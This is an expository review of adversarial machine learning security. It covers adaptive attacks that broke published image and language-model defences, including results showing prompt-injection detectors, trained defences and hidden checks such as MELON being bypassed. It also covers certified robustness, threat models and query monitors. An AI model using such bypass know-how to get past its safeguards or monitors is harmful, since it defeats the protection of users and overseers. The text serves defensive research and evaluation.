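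In another case, the published results should have raised suspicion. The designers reported almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full range from black to white. Such an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A better attack, limited to changes about sixteen times smaller, reduced accuracy to 5%.

Most of the thirteen papers included adaptive attacks, but the researchers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences.

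The same few people did much of this work, and they chose which defences to examine, so their results do not give the failure rate of defences in general. But the individual findings are hard to dispute. Tramèr and colleagues published their code and reported on every defence they had initially selected. They wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences, and all but one team agreed that the attacks worked. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the underlying ideas to work, not that the ideas were worthless.

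### Twelve defences of language models

By 2025 many designers of language-model defences had gone back to testing them with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs they had not adapted. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. They re-examined twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, in a paper they later presented at the USENIX Security conference.

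The defences worked in four ways. Some added instructions to the prompt to keep the model on its task. Others trained the model on examples of attacks. Others used a separate detector to screen the model's inputs or outputs. The remaining two relied on a hidden check, such as asking a model to repeat a secret word and treating the input as suspicious if the model failed.

For each defence, the team picked whichever attack seemed most promising. Some attacks used gradients. In others, a language model proposed prompts and learned from the results. In still others, a search program repeatedly altered the prompts that had come closest to working. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

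| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the adapted automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
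| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

MetaSecAlign shows how much the choice of test matters. Attacks from a fixed set had a reported success rate of 2% against it, but an adapted attack in the same simulated office setting succeeded 96% of the time. The results for MELON give a rough measure of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same action both times. The search program beat it 76% of the time without these details and 95% of the time with them. Secrecy helped a little, but would not have made MELON safe to rely on.

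The percentages come from different tests, so they do not show which defence is best. They also rest on assumptions that favour the attacker. For example, the attacks on detectors had access to the detector's confidence in each attempt, which a company could choose not to reveal. People in the contest had less information and still succeeded in every scenario. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues could compare them directly, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants in 100%. The contestants' figure counts a scenario as broken if any of them broke it, so it measures what a motivated crowd can do, not what one typical attacker would manage.

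Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated attackers, but they object to calling a defence robust just because it stopped attacks its designers already knew about. The concession matters to critics who think the worst-case standard discourages useful defences.

### Proofs of robustness

A proof would end the cycle of defence and attack, at least for the attacks it covers. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a given size, including changes no one has thought of, can alter a model's answer for a particular input.

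One way to get such a guarantee is to limit how fast the model's output can change. Suppose a model gives a photograph a score $f(x)$, and says "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that moving the input a distance $r$ can never change the score by more than $Kr$. To change the answer, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, which takes a distance of at least

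$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

With a score of 0.3 and $K=1$, no change to the input smaller than 0.3 can switch the label from cat to dog. With more than two labels, the same kind of bound has to hold against each alternative.

It is hard to find a small $K$ for a deep network. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid limit for the whole network, but often one too loose to be useful. If each of 32 layers could stretch distances by up to 20%, the product would be about 340, and the guaranteed distance would shrink by that factor. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building the network from operations that never stretch distances, such as rotations, so $K$ stays at 1 however many layers there are. This allowed them to train models with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier models of this type had fewer than about a hundred million.

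They tested the models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Their largest model, trained for a distance of 1, classified 41% of the unaltered photographs correctly. It was both correct and provably safe from any change within that distance on 22.4% of all the photographs, up from 14.2% for the earlier model they compared it with. A version trained for the much smaller distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, was correct and provably safe within that distance on 41.2%. Doubling the parameters from one to two billion added about one percentage point in each case.

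Randomized smoothing gives better figures but a weaker kind of guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Moving the original photograph slightly changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so a clear majority cannot suddenly disappear. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, the answer cannot change within a distance of

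$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on a bell curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, a majority of 90% to 10% guarantees a distance of 0.64, and a majority of 99% to 1% guarantees 1.16. The true probabilities are unknown, so the defender estimates them from a sample and accepts a small chance of issuing a false certificate.

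In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) clean each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it, and train the classifier to cope with the mistakes the cleaning introduces. On ImageNet, their method was correct and certified for 74% of photographs at a distance of 0.5, 64% at a distance of 1 and 29% at a distance of 3. They tested only 100 photographs, so a difference of a few points from another method could be due to chance. Each certificate required 10,000 noisy copies and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) called provable defences impractical because they greatly increase the computation needed to run a model. That criticism is fair for smoothing, but the models of Hu and colleagues process each photograph only once.

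The distances are very small. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 lets an attacker change one value in one pixel from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a photograph with 150,000 colour values, each value changes by less than one of the 255 steps in brightness. Changing every value in that photograph by 8 steps, the usual limit in tests on small photographs, would take a distance of about 12. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, and it applies to only one photograph.

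Attackers can also defeat a system that has been proven secure. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out that any proof about software is about a simplified description of it. The system may fail even though the proof is correct, because an attacker may exploit something the description leaves out. For an image classifier, that could be a sticker on the photographed object or a bug in the program that opens the file.

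### Hardness inversion

Without a proof, a defender's only evidence of security is that attacks have failed, and the failure of one attack doesn't show that others would fail too. Sometimes the results show that a test was too weak.

Suppose a white-box attack fools a model on 30% of images, while a black-box attack with the same limit on how much it can change each image fools it on 45%. An attacker who can see inside the model could ignore that information and run the black-box attack, so the true white-box figure is at least 45%. The white-box test understated it by at least 15 percentage points. This pattern, in which attackers do better in the setting that should be harder for them, is called hardness inversion. The usual cause is gradient masking, which weakens attacks that use the gradient but does not affect attacks that only try inputs and observe the outputs.

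*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that a black-box attack did more damage to two earlier defences, CAAA and SODEF, than AutoAttack, the standard package for testing image defences. Designers may also mask gradients without meaning to. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a model that resisted gradient attacks unusually well after researchers had merely trained an extra network in front of an existing classifier. The model had none of the components that usually cause masking, yet the evidence pointed to masking. The paper discusses what this could mean for automatic tests such as AutoAttack.

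Carlini and colleagues list other checks for a faulty test. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step. Giving the attacker more freedom should raise the success rate, and with enough freedom the model should do no better than guessing. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, since an average can hide cases where only the black-box attack succeeds. None of these checks can show that a defence works, because a test may pass all of them and still miss an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

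Hardness inversion is a fault in the measurement, so it does not contradict the argument that a defense that survives a stronger attacker also covers weaker ones. Properly tested models that resist stronger attacks usually resist weaker ones too. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found that image models built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better.

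The warning sign is much harder to use with language models, because it is nearly always present. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people with little information about the system did better than automated attacks that had more. A result like that would cast doubt on the automated test in image research, but it was normal for language models in 2025. Surviving an automated white-box attack was therefore weak evidence that a defence could withstand a skilled person.

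### Whether language models have a measurable worst case

The most serious challenge to applying this standard to language models comes from a paper co-written by Carlini and Tramèr, two of the researchers who did most to establish it. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on attacking and defending language models is not making progress, because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for image classifiers.

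A successful attack is harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier. A program can check whether a classifier has labeled a cat as a dog, but there is no such test for whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The set of possible attacks is also hard to define. A chatbot should withhold certain information whatever the user writes, so researchers usually allow any prompt. They then have to exclude trivial prompts, such as one that contains the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, but they have no agreed rule for doing so.

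Some researchers go further and assume the attacker can retrain the model. This makes sense for language models whose parameters are public, because the attacker wants dangerous information and does not care if the rest of the model gets worse. It would be pointless for an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain it can make it inaccurate. Retraining also gives the attacker far more options, so testing a defence properly takes much more work.

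Even with the problem defined, nobody can reliably find the worst case. An attack on an image can adjust each pixel slightly and check whether the result improves. Text consists of separate words, and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Researchers therefore often aim for something easier to measure, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing. Rando and colleagues note that people still found the best attacks by hand, using methods such as role play or long conversations that are hard to turn into an automatic search. If $\mathcal{A}$ has no clear boundary, nobody can agree on how to measure $\ell$, and no method reliably finds the maximum, then designers cannot yet test a system against "the strongest attacker".

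Defences are also hard to evaluate. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge will score very well, because it blocks the answers the judge would have counted. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

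Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that slow progress is to be expected now that the field has moved from toy problems to the real one. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of average attacks, but say that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. But if, as they also say, nobody can measure the worst case well, it is hard to be sure how little it has improved. A model that once produced harmful answers in response to a simple request, and now does so only after days of expert effort, has the same worst case by a strict standard but is much safer by most others.

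In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini separated three goals that researchers tend to mix up: making models more reliable in general, making them withstand the worst possible attack, and protecting them from practical attacks. He showed how far defences against small changes to images had come, and the result that had surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet. But he then asked, "Who even is the adversary here?" He saw more hope in work on practical attacks, and called for research on attacking and defending systems that people use.

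Rando and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think it is worth showing that someone can make a deployed chatbot do serious harm, even if nobody can define harm exactly. But they think research meant to improve scientific understanding should use narrow problems with clear rules, so that people can tell whether a new defence is better than an old one. The work on small changes to images did this. They ask authors to state which purpose a paper serves, so that others can judge it accordingly.

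## The case for designing against plausible attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who would need to carry out the attacks on images that so many papers proposed defences against. They examined well over fifty of these papers. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a fixed numerical limit. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but few mentioned a real system under threat, and almost none discussed one at length.

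Gilmer and colleagues thought that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should name at least one real system, and someone with a motive to attack it, that fits those rules. They did not object to studying small changes as a scientific puzzle, and they exempted the older work on spam and malware, which took its assumptions from real attackers. Goodfellow had helped invent the rules for small changes, which he, Shlens and Szegedy meant as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. According to the 2018 paper, the best solutions came from training directly on the toy problem and did not seem to carry over.

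### Five kinds of input

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit to the model. The most restricted attacker has to take a given input and change it so slightly that nobody could tell it from the original, which they called an indistinguishable perturbation. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to work this way and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps an attacker, who may escape notice for longer or deny the attack more easily. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change will make a visible one or start from a different image. The usual numerical limit on the size of a change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it changes many pixel values by large amounts.

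A content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given input, but the attacker may change it in any way that leaves the content intact. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to get it past software that looks for copyrighted video, so they crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers can see these changes but don't mind them, because they can still watch the fight.

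An attacker who supplies a non-suspicious input has no original to preserve and only has to avoid arousing suspicion. Suppose cameras at a building check faces against a list of banned people while guards watch for odd behaviour. Any banned person can try to get in wearing any disguise that passes for a real, uncovered face. Gilmer and colleagues also considered a television advertisement that hides a command to a voice assistant in the viewer's home. They acknowledged that this works only if the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. The hidden command resembles the prompt injections later used against language models.

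Spam is the standard example of a content-constrained input. The spammer can write anything that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that still does its damage. Neither starts from a randomly chosen example. Finally, an attacker may face no constraint on the input at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything up to the camera, and nobody is there to find it suspicious. Most jailbreaks are also unconstrained, since the user writes the whole prompt.

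One objection is that such a list contains only what its compilers thought of. Gilmer and colleagues called their scenarios sketches and said they did not fully understand the systems involved. Designers of text filters had once failed to plan for spam inside images. The team could not find a scenario that called for invisible changes, which suggests that such scenarios are rare, but they acknowledged that one might turn up. The worst-case approach has the same problem, because somebody has to think of the set of changes over which to take the worst case. A leading defence for handwritten digits had withstood every attack within its pixel limit, but it failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background of the images.

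### The stop sign and the test set attack

Papers on small changes to inputs often used the example of a stop sign that an attacker has subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Making such a sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the car's model, from another angle or in different light. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over. Covering it with a bag would also work. Both attacks work from every angle and require no knowledge of machine learning.

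Stop signs blow down in the wind, some junctions that need one have none, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers of self-driving cars therefore have to handle missing and misleading signs whether or not anyone attacks the car. If a new classifier resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often, the car may not be safer.

Other popular examples are also weak. A driver might design a number plate that traffic-camera software misreads, but the photograph would then go to a human reviewer. A clear spray intended to overexpose the plate in photographs would defeat both the software and the reviewer. A forger might alter a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount, but the bank would reverse the payment once a teller looked at the image. In each case the attacker has an easier method that does not depend on fooling a model.

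Gilmer and colleagues then proposed a simple check on any set of rules, called the test set attack. A test set is a collection of ordinary examples, not used in training, on which researchers measure a model's accuracy. In the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered, ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a model errs on 5% of inputs, an attacker with 20 independent tries has a 64% chance of at least one success. If a defence against small changes raises the ordinary error rate to 10%, the chance rises to 88%. Many of the defences in the survey raised the ordinary error rate and so made this attack easier.

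People were already doing something similar for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and presumably needed no expertise in machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that designers should assume any loss of ordinary accuracy makes a system less secure, because a classifier that misclassifies more of the inputs an attacker could submit should generally be easier to attack.

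Goodfellow disagreed, and his view has its own subsection in the paper. He thought the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. His example was the attack that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient. This attack produces only one altered image per photograph, so the errors it finds take up no measurable share of all possible images. Yet anyone can run it, and it succeeds against most undefended models with very high probability.

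His objection limits what the test set attack can prove. Waiting for an ordinary error works for an attacker who can try many times and will accept any mistake, but it is much less useful to a pirate who wants to stream one particular boxing match. Suppose one model misreads 5% of images unpredictably, and another misreads only 1% but also fails whenever a certain sticker is in view. The pirate would much rather face the second model.

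Goodfellow thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. He argued that designers should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose a model accordingly. In one comparison he used, the robust model was a better choice than the undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks.

### A filter for misspelled spam

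Gilmer and colleagues gave a spam filter as their example of good practice. Spammers were disguising telltale words by swapping, repeating or inserting characters, so filters looking for whole words missed them. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, in *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*, borrowed a technique that biologists had developed to compare mutating genes. The technique compares strings of characters and accepts near matches.

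A simplified version shows why this helps. The filter cuts "lottery" into overlapping runs of three letters: lot, ott, tte, ter, ery. If a spammer writes "l0ttery" with a zero, only the last three runs still match exactly. If the filter lets one character in each run differ, all five match, and the misspelling doesn't help the spammer. But innocent words that look similar may also match.

The filter still made mistakes, so it was not secure in the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues noted that years later nobody had built a perfect one. They thought the work made practical sense because so many spammers were using this trick at the time, and would have made much less sense without that connection to real email.

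But once a defence is in use, the attacks that were common before may no longer be the most likely. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender can collect samples of an attack and train on them only while the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model. Once attackers adapt, as they did to prompt sandwiching in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the old samples are out of date.

Email providers can accept this because they can keep updating their filters as spam changes. A defence built for last month's misspellings is useful if it stops a lot of spam before spammers change tactics and someone is ready to replace it when they do. The approach is much less suitable for a system whose owner cannot update it quickly.

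### Why most possible attacks never happen

Another reason to ignore some attacks is economic. According to one survey, about 20% of internet users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, but far fewer lose money to attackers who guess it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain the difference. Most internet criminals try the same method on a huge number of strangers, rather than studying one victim to find the weakest point, as security advice usually assumes. The method therefore has to make money on average.

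Suppose an attacker tries one method on $N$ people. Person $i$ falls for it with probability $p_i$, and the attacker then gains $G_i$ unless a bank or other company stops the fraud, which happens with probability $q$. If the whole campaign costs $C(N)$, the expected profit is

$$U=(1-q)\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_iG_i-C(N).$$

In their main example, a bank account holds $100 and its owner's password is the name of her dog. An attacker who knows this can easily take the money. But suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one customer in a million, so looking up a million people yields $100. Since the method is simple, others will try it too, and if 100 attackers compete for the same account, each can expect $1.

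The percentages are invented, and their independence is doubtful, since people who reveal their dog's name online may well reveal other things. But even if the yield were several times higher, the attack would still be a poor way to make money. The same reasoning implies that a weak password is more dangerous when many people use it, and that users can all be careless without much harm if they are careless in different ways.

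A profitable attack may still not happen if criminals have an easier one. Researchers found a way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without the correct PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it because the same terminals also accepted US-issued cards, which had no PIN protection.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, turned this into advice about which attacks to neglect. Even if the world had two million cybercriminals, its two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users cannot have a determined attacker of their own. Herley separated attacks that take little more effort when the number of victims doubles, such as mass phishing emails, from attacks that take effort for each victim. Everyone has to defend against the mass attacks, so any attacks that can be ignored are among those that take effort for each victim.

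An attacker who spends effort on each victim has to pick victims well. Let $d$ be the share of people who would be profitable to attack, and $T$ the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When both are small, whatever signs the attacker goes by must be roughly

$$\frac{T}{d}$$

times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the ratio is 500. For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms under which a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. The attacker would need a test some 35 times more discriminating than one that doctors have refined over decades on millions of patients.

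Herley would therefore give low priority to attacks whose profitable victims are rare and hard to recognise, or whose proceeds are hard to turn into cash. Spying on people's screens from nearby is an example. He accepts that defenders will sometimes misjudge an attack and have to correct themselves after it has begun to succeed, which means somebody will be harmed first.

The argument covers criminals who want money from strangers. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who know their victim, want revenge or fame, or pursue a single target persistently with large resources. An attacker who wants one particular person's account does look for the weakest point, so that person cannot safely neglect any defence.

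Neither paper is about machine learning, and their reasoning fits some attacks on machine learning systems better than others. If an attacker has to design and print a special sticker for each stop sign, the effort grows with the number of targets. A jailbreak may take an expert days to find, but anyone can then copy the prompt with almost no effort. Under Herley's division, it becomes a mass attack once someone posts it online, so a chatbot company could not dismiss it for being hard to discover. The user who copies it may not want money, which makes the gain harder to estimate.

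### Claims that no evidence can refute

One advantage of worst-case claims, given in the previous section, is that a single counterexample can refute them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that this is true only of claims that a defence is sufficient. One successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is enough to keep a system safe, but only a system that is secure without the measure could refute the claim that it is necessary. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, because an attack might still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even this does not refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

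As a result, defensive measures accumulate, because a newly discovered attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Each measure protects against some attack, but nobody can follow all of them. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. For 100 accounts with random passwords of moderate strength, a person would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

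Herley recommends stating in advance the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference, so that a failure to find one counts against it. Claiming only that the measure improves security does not help. If people who use it come to harm as often as people who don't, its supporters can reply that it makes no difference until a serious attack happens, or that the attack is so rare that a study would need millions of users to detect an effect. Both replies may be correct.

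Researchers have refuted many claims that a defence is sufficient to stop any change below a given size from fooling an image classifier. No experiment could refute the separate claim that such a defence is necessary for the classifier to be secure. Rigorous worst-case testing therefore shows whether a defence works against a defined attack, but gives no evidence that anyone needs the defence.

People who plan for plausible attackers have a related difficulty. Their claim that nobody will attempt a certain attack can be refuted only when somebody attempts it, and the victim may be a defender who relied on that claim.

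### Threat models that include costs

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, later brought the economic argument into machine learning. Their paper *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021.

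| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Tested only deep learning | 89% |
| Used image data | 63% |
| Studied malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |
| Experimented on real machine learning systems | 20% |
| Made no mention of economics | 27% |

Apruzzese and colleagues complained that the papers together left large areas almost unstudied, including areas with known criminals, though they did not think any single paper was wrong to make its choices. The 27% figure for economics also understates how much the papers neglected cost, because a paper that mentioned cost once was left out of it. More than half of the papers tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, but they often left out human time and skill. In an evasion contest that the group studied, the winners sent the fewest queries but took far longer than the team in third place. The review ends before the release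 of ChatGPT, so it does not cover research on chatbots.

Apruzzese and colleagues drew four recommendations from this and their own experience. Threat models should describe what the attacker knows about and can do to each part of a system, and should include the costs to both attacker and defender. Companies and academics should work together, since outsiders rarely know how a commercial system is built. Researchers should publish their code without fear of blame for honest mistakes, so that others can find and correct them.

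Apruzzese and colleagues propose adding an analysis of costs to the steps of proactive defence that Biggio and Roli had recommended. They would first judge how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker stands to gain with what the attack costs. They would then combine that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and ask whether the risk justifies the cost of a countermeasure. A very harmful attack might not justify one if hardly anybody would bother to carry it out.

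The procedure requires separate figures for the attacker's gain and the defender's loss, because a vandal may earn nothing from an attack that costs a company millions. The procedure also requires an estimate of human effort, which Apruzzese and colleagues suggest basing on how long programmers took to write the code. They call this method imperfect, and it would miss the time spent on ideas that never became code.

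Forecasts of attacker behaviour can also exaggerate the threat. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues found little evidence of adversarial examples outside research, although they warned that investigators usually cannot tell whether an attacker calculated a gradient or made a good guess.

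Some researchers would object that a defence tested only against attackers with limited knowledge violates Kerckhoffs's principle. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that such attackers are common, so stopping them is valuable even if a better-informed attacker could get through. They also cite work on privacy attacks in which attackers with limited knowledge did almost as well as fully informed ones. In such cases, a defence that stops only the less informed attackers probably has a fault that the test missed.

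In July 2022 Battista Biggio argued about these priorities on Twitter with Joshua Saxe and Konstantin Berlin of the security company Sophos. Berlin asked why his team should prioritise adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors. He thought calculating the change to a malicious file took little effort compared with building a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no recognisable mark in common. He bet that if criminals used most of the published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours.

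Biggio answered that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that some designs, such as neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others and did not learn what people expected. They had never set out to beat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both sides had a point, because Berlin had in mind criminals attacking on a large scale, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker. Nobody tested Berlin's bet, and it would not apply to an intruder who used an attack once against one valuable target.

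Biggio's answer is a defence of basic research, similar to one Goodfellow had made in a footnote to the 2018 paper. Goodfellow wrote that studying small changes could reveal how deep networks work and where they fail, which might later help with practical security. His co-authors were willing to accept such work as a contribution to machine learning, as long as nobody presented it as protection against a threat they could not describe. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise consider it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker who knows everything, while companies with limited budgets deal with common threats first.

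Rando and colleagues drew a similar line in 2026 for research on chatbots. Nasr and colleagues had kept to the stricter standard a year earlier. The Berlin researchers could fairly ask what criminal would pay for a day on a cluster of processors, but the participants in Nasr and colleagues' online contest did not need a cluster.

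## The case for securing the whole system

The debate over whether to plan for the strongest attacker or the most plausible one usually concerns a single model, and whether someone can make a classifier err or a chatbot misbehave. Some researchers argue that the model is one component among many, and that an attacker gains nothing until the whole system does something harmful. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, came to this view after attacking machine learning products with millions of users. They had full access to the products' inner workings, and the weaknesses they found often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to reject an invalid input, for example, later models processed data they were never designed to handle, a problem that making each model more accurate would not have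 fixed.

### Work factor and defence in depth

Security engineers try to raise a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it, by far more than the effort they put into the defence, because they rarely expect to make the system impossible to break. Suppose an attack on an image classifier takes 60 attempts, and the operator locks an account after five suspicious images. The attacker now needs 12 accounts. If each account requires a working phone number, this small software change makes the attack much more expensive, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

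Evtimov and colleagues thought lockouts were promising because their own attacks seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and parameter. They also recommend inputs that are hard to fake. An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel, but one trying to fool a camera must print or project something that works in the real world. On video, such attacks tended to work in some frames and fail in others, and a system could treat this flickering as a warning. They based this advice on professional experience and did not measure how much effort any of these steps adds for an attacker.

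Defence in depth means using several different defences, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook does this. A spammer trying to post a pornographic picture with a link would face four layers. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, and stops the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The activity layer checks how fast the account posts and whom it contacts, among other behaviour, because spammers have to behave differently from ordinary users to reach enough people. Only the application layer examines the picture itself, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack in their papers.

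Spammers blocked by Facebook usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may face a lower limit on how often it can post. A separate step then chooses a response, such as deleting the post, banning the account, showing a puzzle or waiting. The same post can therefore get different responses on different days. This would badly disrupt Lowd and Meek's attack, which relied on consistent answers from the filter.

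The layers work best against people who operate on a large scale. Someone who posts one hateful picture from a genuine account, at a normal pace, gives the earlier layers nothing to detect. Apruzzese and colleagues say that most violations in the application layer are small-scale like this. The classifier is then the only defence left, so the other layers do not make its robustness any less important in these cases.

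### Different standards for attacks and defences

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers neglect such measures because reviewers judge attacks and defences by different standards. An attack has to work only once, under conditions its designers choose, while a defence has to withstand every attack, including future ones. Under the usual threat model, the attacker can also bypass anything outside the machine learning model. All 31 defences against evasion in an open-source IBM toolbox either modify the model or filter its inputs.

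Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper about software for detecting improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows everything about the detection model and requests extra records to disguise the request that matters. A less informed version of the attacker still knows 30% of a week's requests, or about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues calculated that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140. That estimate is rough, since one patient may generate several requests, but the true number would have to be more than 170 times higher to reach 24,700. They also doubted that medical staff could obtain the model without help from the hospital's IT department, and anyone with that help could bypass the detector.

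By one count, two leading security conferences in 2023 had 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted more broadly, using the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defence paper. The ratio was 2.10 in security venues and 1.12 in AI venues, and several large AI conferences had more defence papers than attack papers.

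The overall figure depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the black-box review and rises to 1.92 without the certified robustness review. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews show how reviewers see the field, which may differ from what the field produces.

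Zhang also considers two arguments that the imbalance is not a problem. The first is that researchers may need to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new areas, but finds it less convincing for adversarial examples, which people have studied for years. The second is that useful defences already exist, but companies struggle to deploy them because they slow systems down or require new hardware, which more papers would not solve. Zhang partly agrees and calls for more investment in deployment as well as research.

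Neither count shows that reviewers are unfair, since they had good reason to be strict after so many published defences had failed. Eykholt and colleagues' point about the threat model is stronger, because it is reasonable to demand that a defence stop every attack on the list only if those attacks could happen.

### Catching attackers while they prepare

An attacker usually has to query a model repeatedly to find an input that fools it, and the queries resemble each other because each is a small change to the last. Eykholt and colleagues tested whether a system could detect this similarity. They attacked a classifier of small colour photographs 100 times in each setting, always starting from an image it had classified correctly. With no monitor, every attack eventually succeeded. They then added Blacklight, a monitor that computes a fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm if the fingerprint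 closely matches one of the last 50. An attack now succeeded only if it fooled the classifier before the alarm was raised.

| How the classifier was trained | White-box attacks caught, out of 100 | Black-box attacks caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59 | 76 |
| Adversarial training | 93 | 87 |

Adversarial training helped the monitor by making the attack take longer. With no monitor, the white-box attack needed about seven rounds against the adversarially trained classifier and about two against the ordinary one. When a monitor is present, each extra round gives it another chance to detect the attack. The experiment therefore supports combining a robust model with a monitor more than it supports replacing the robust model with one.

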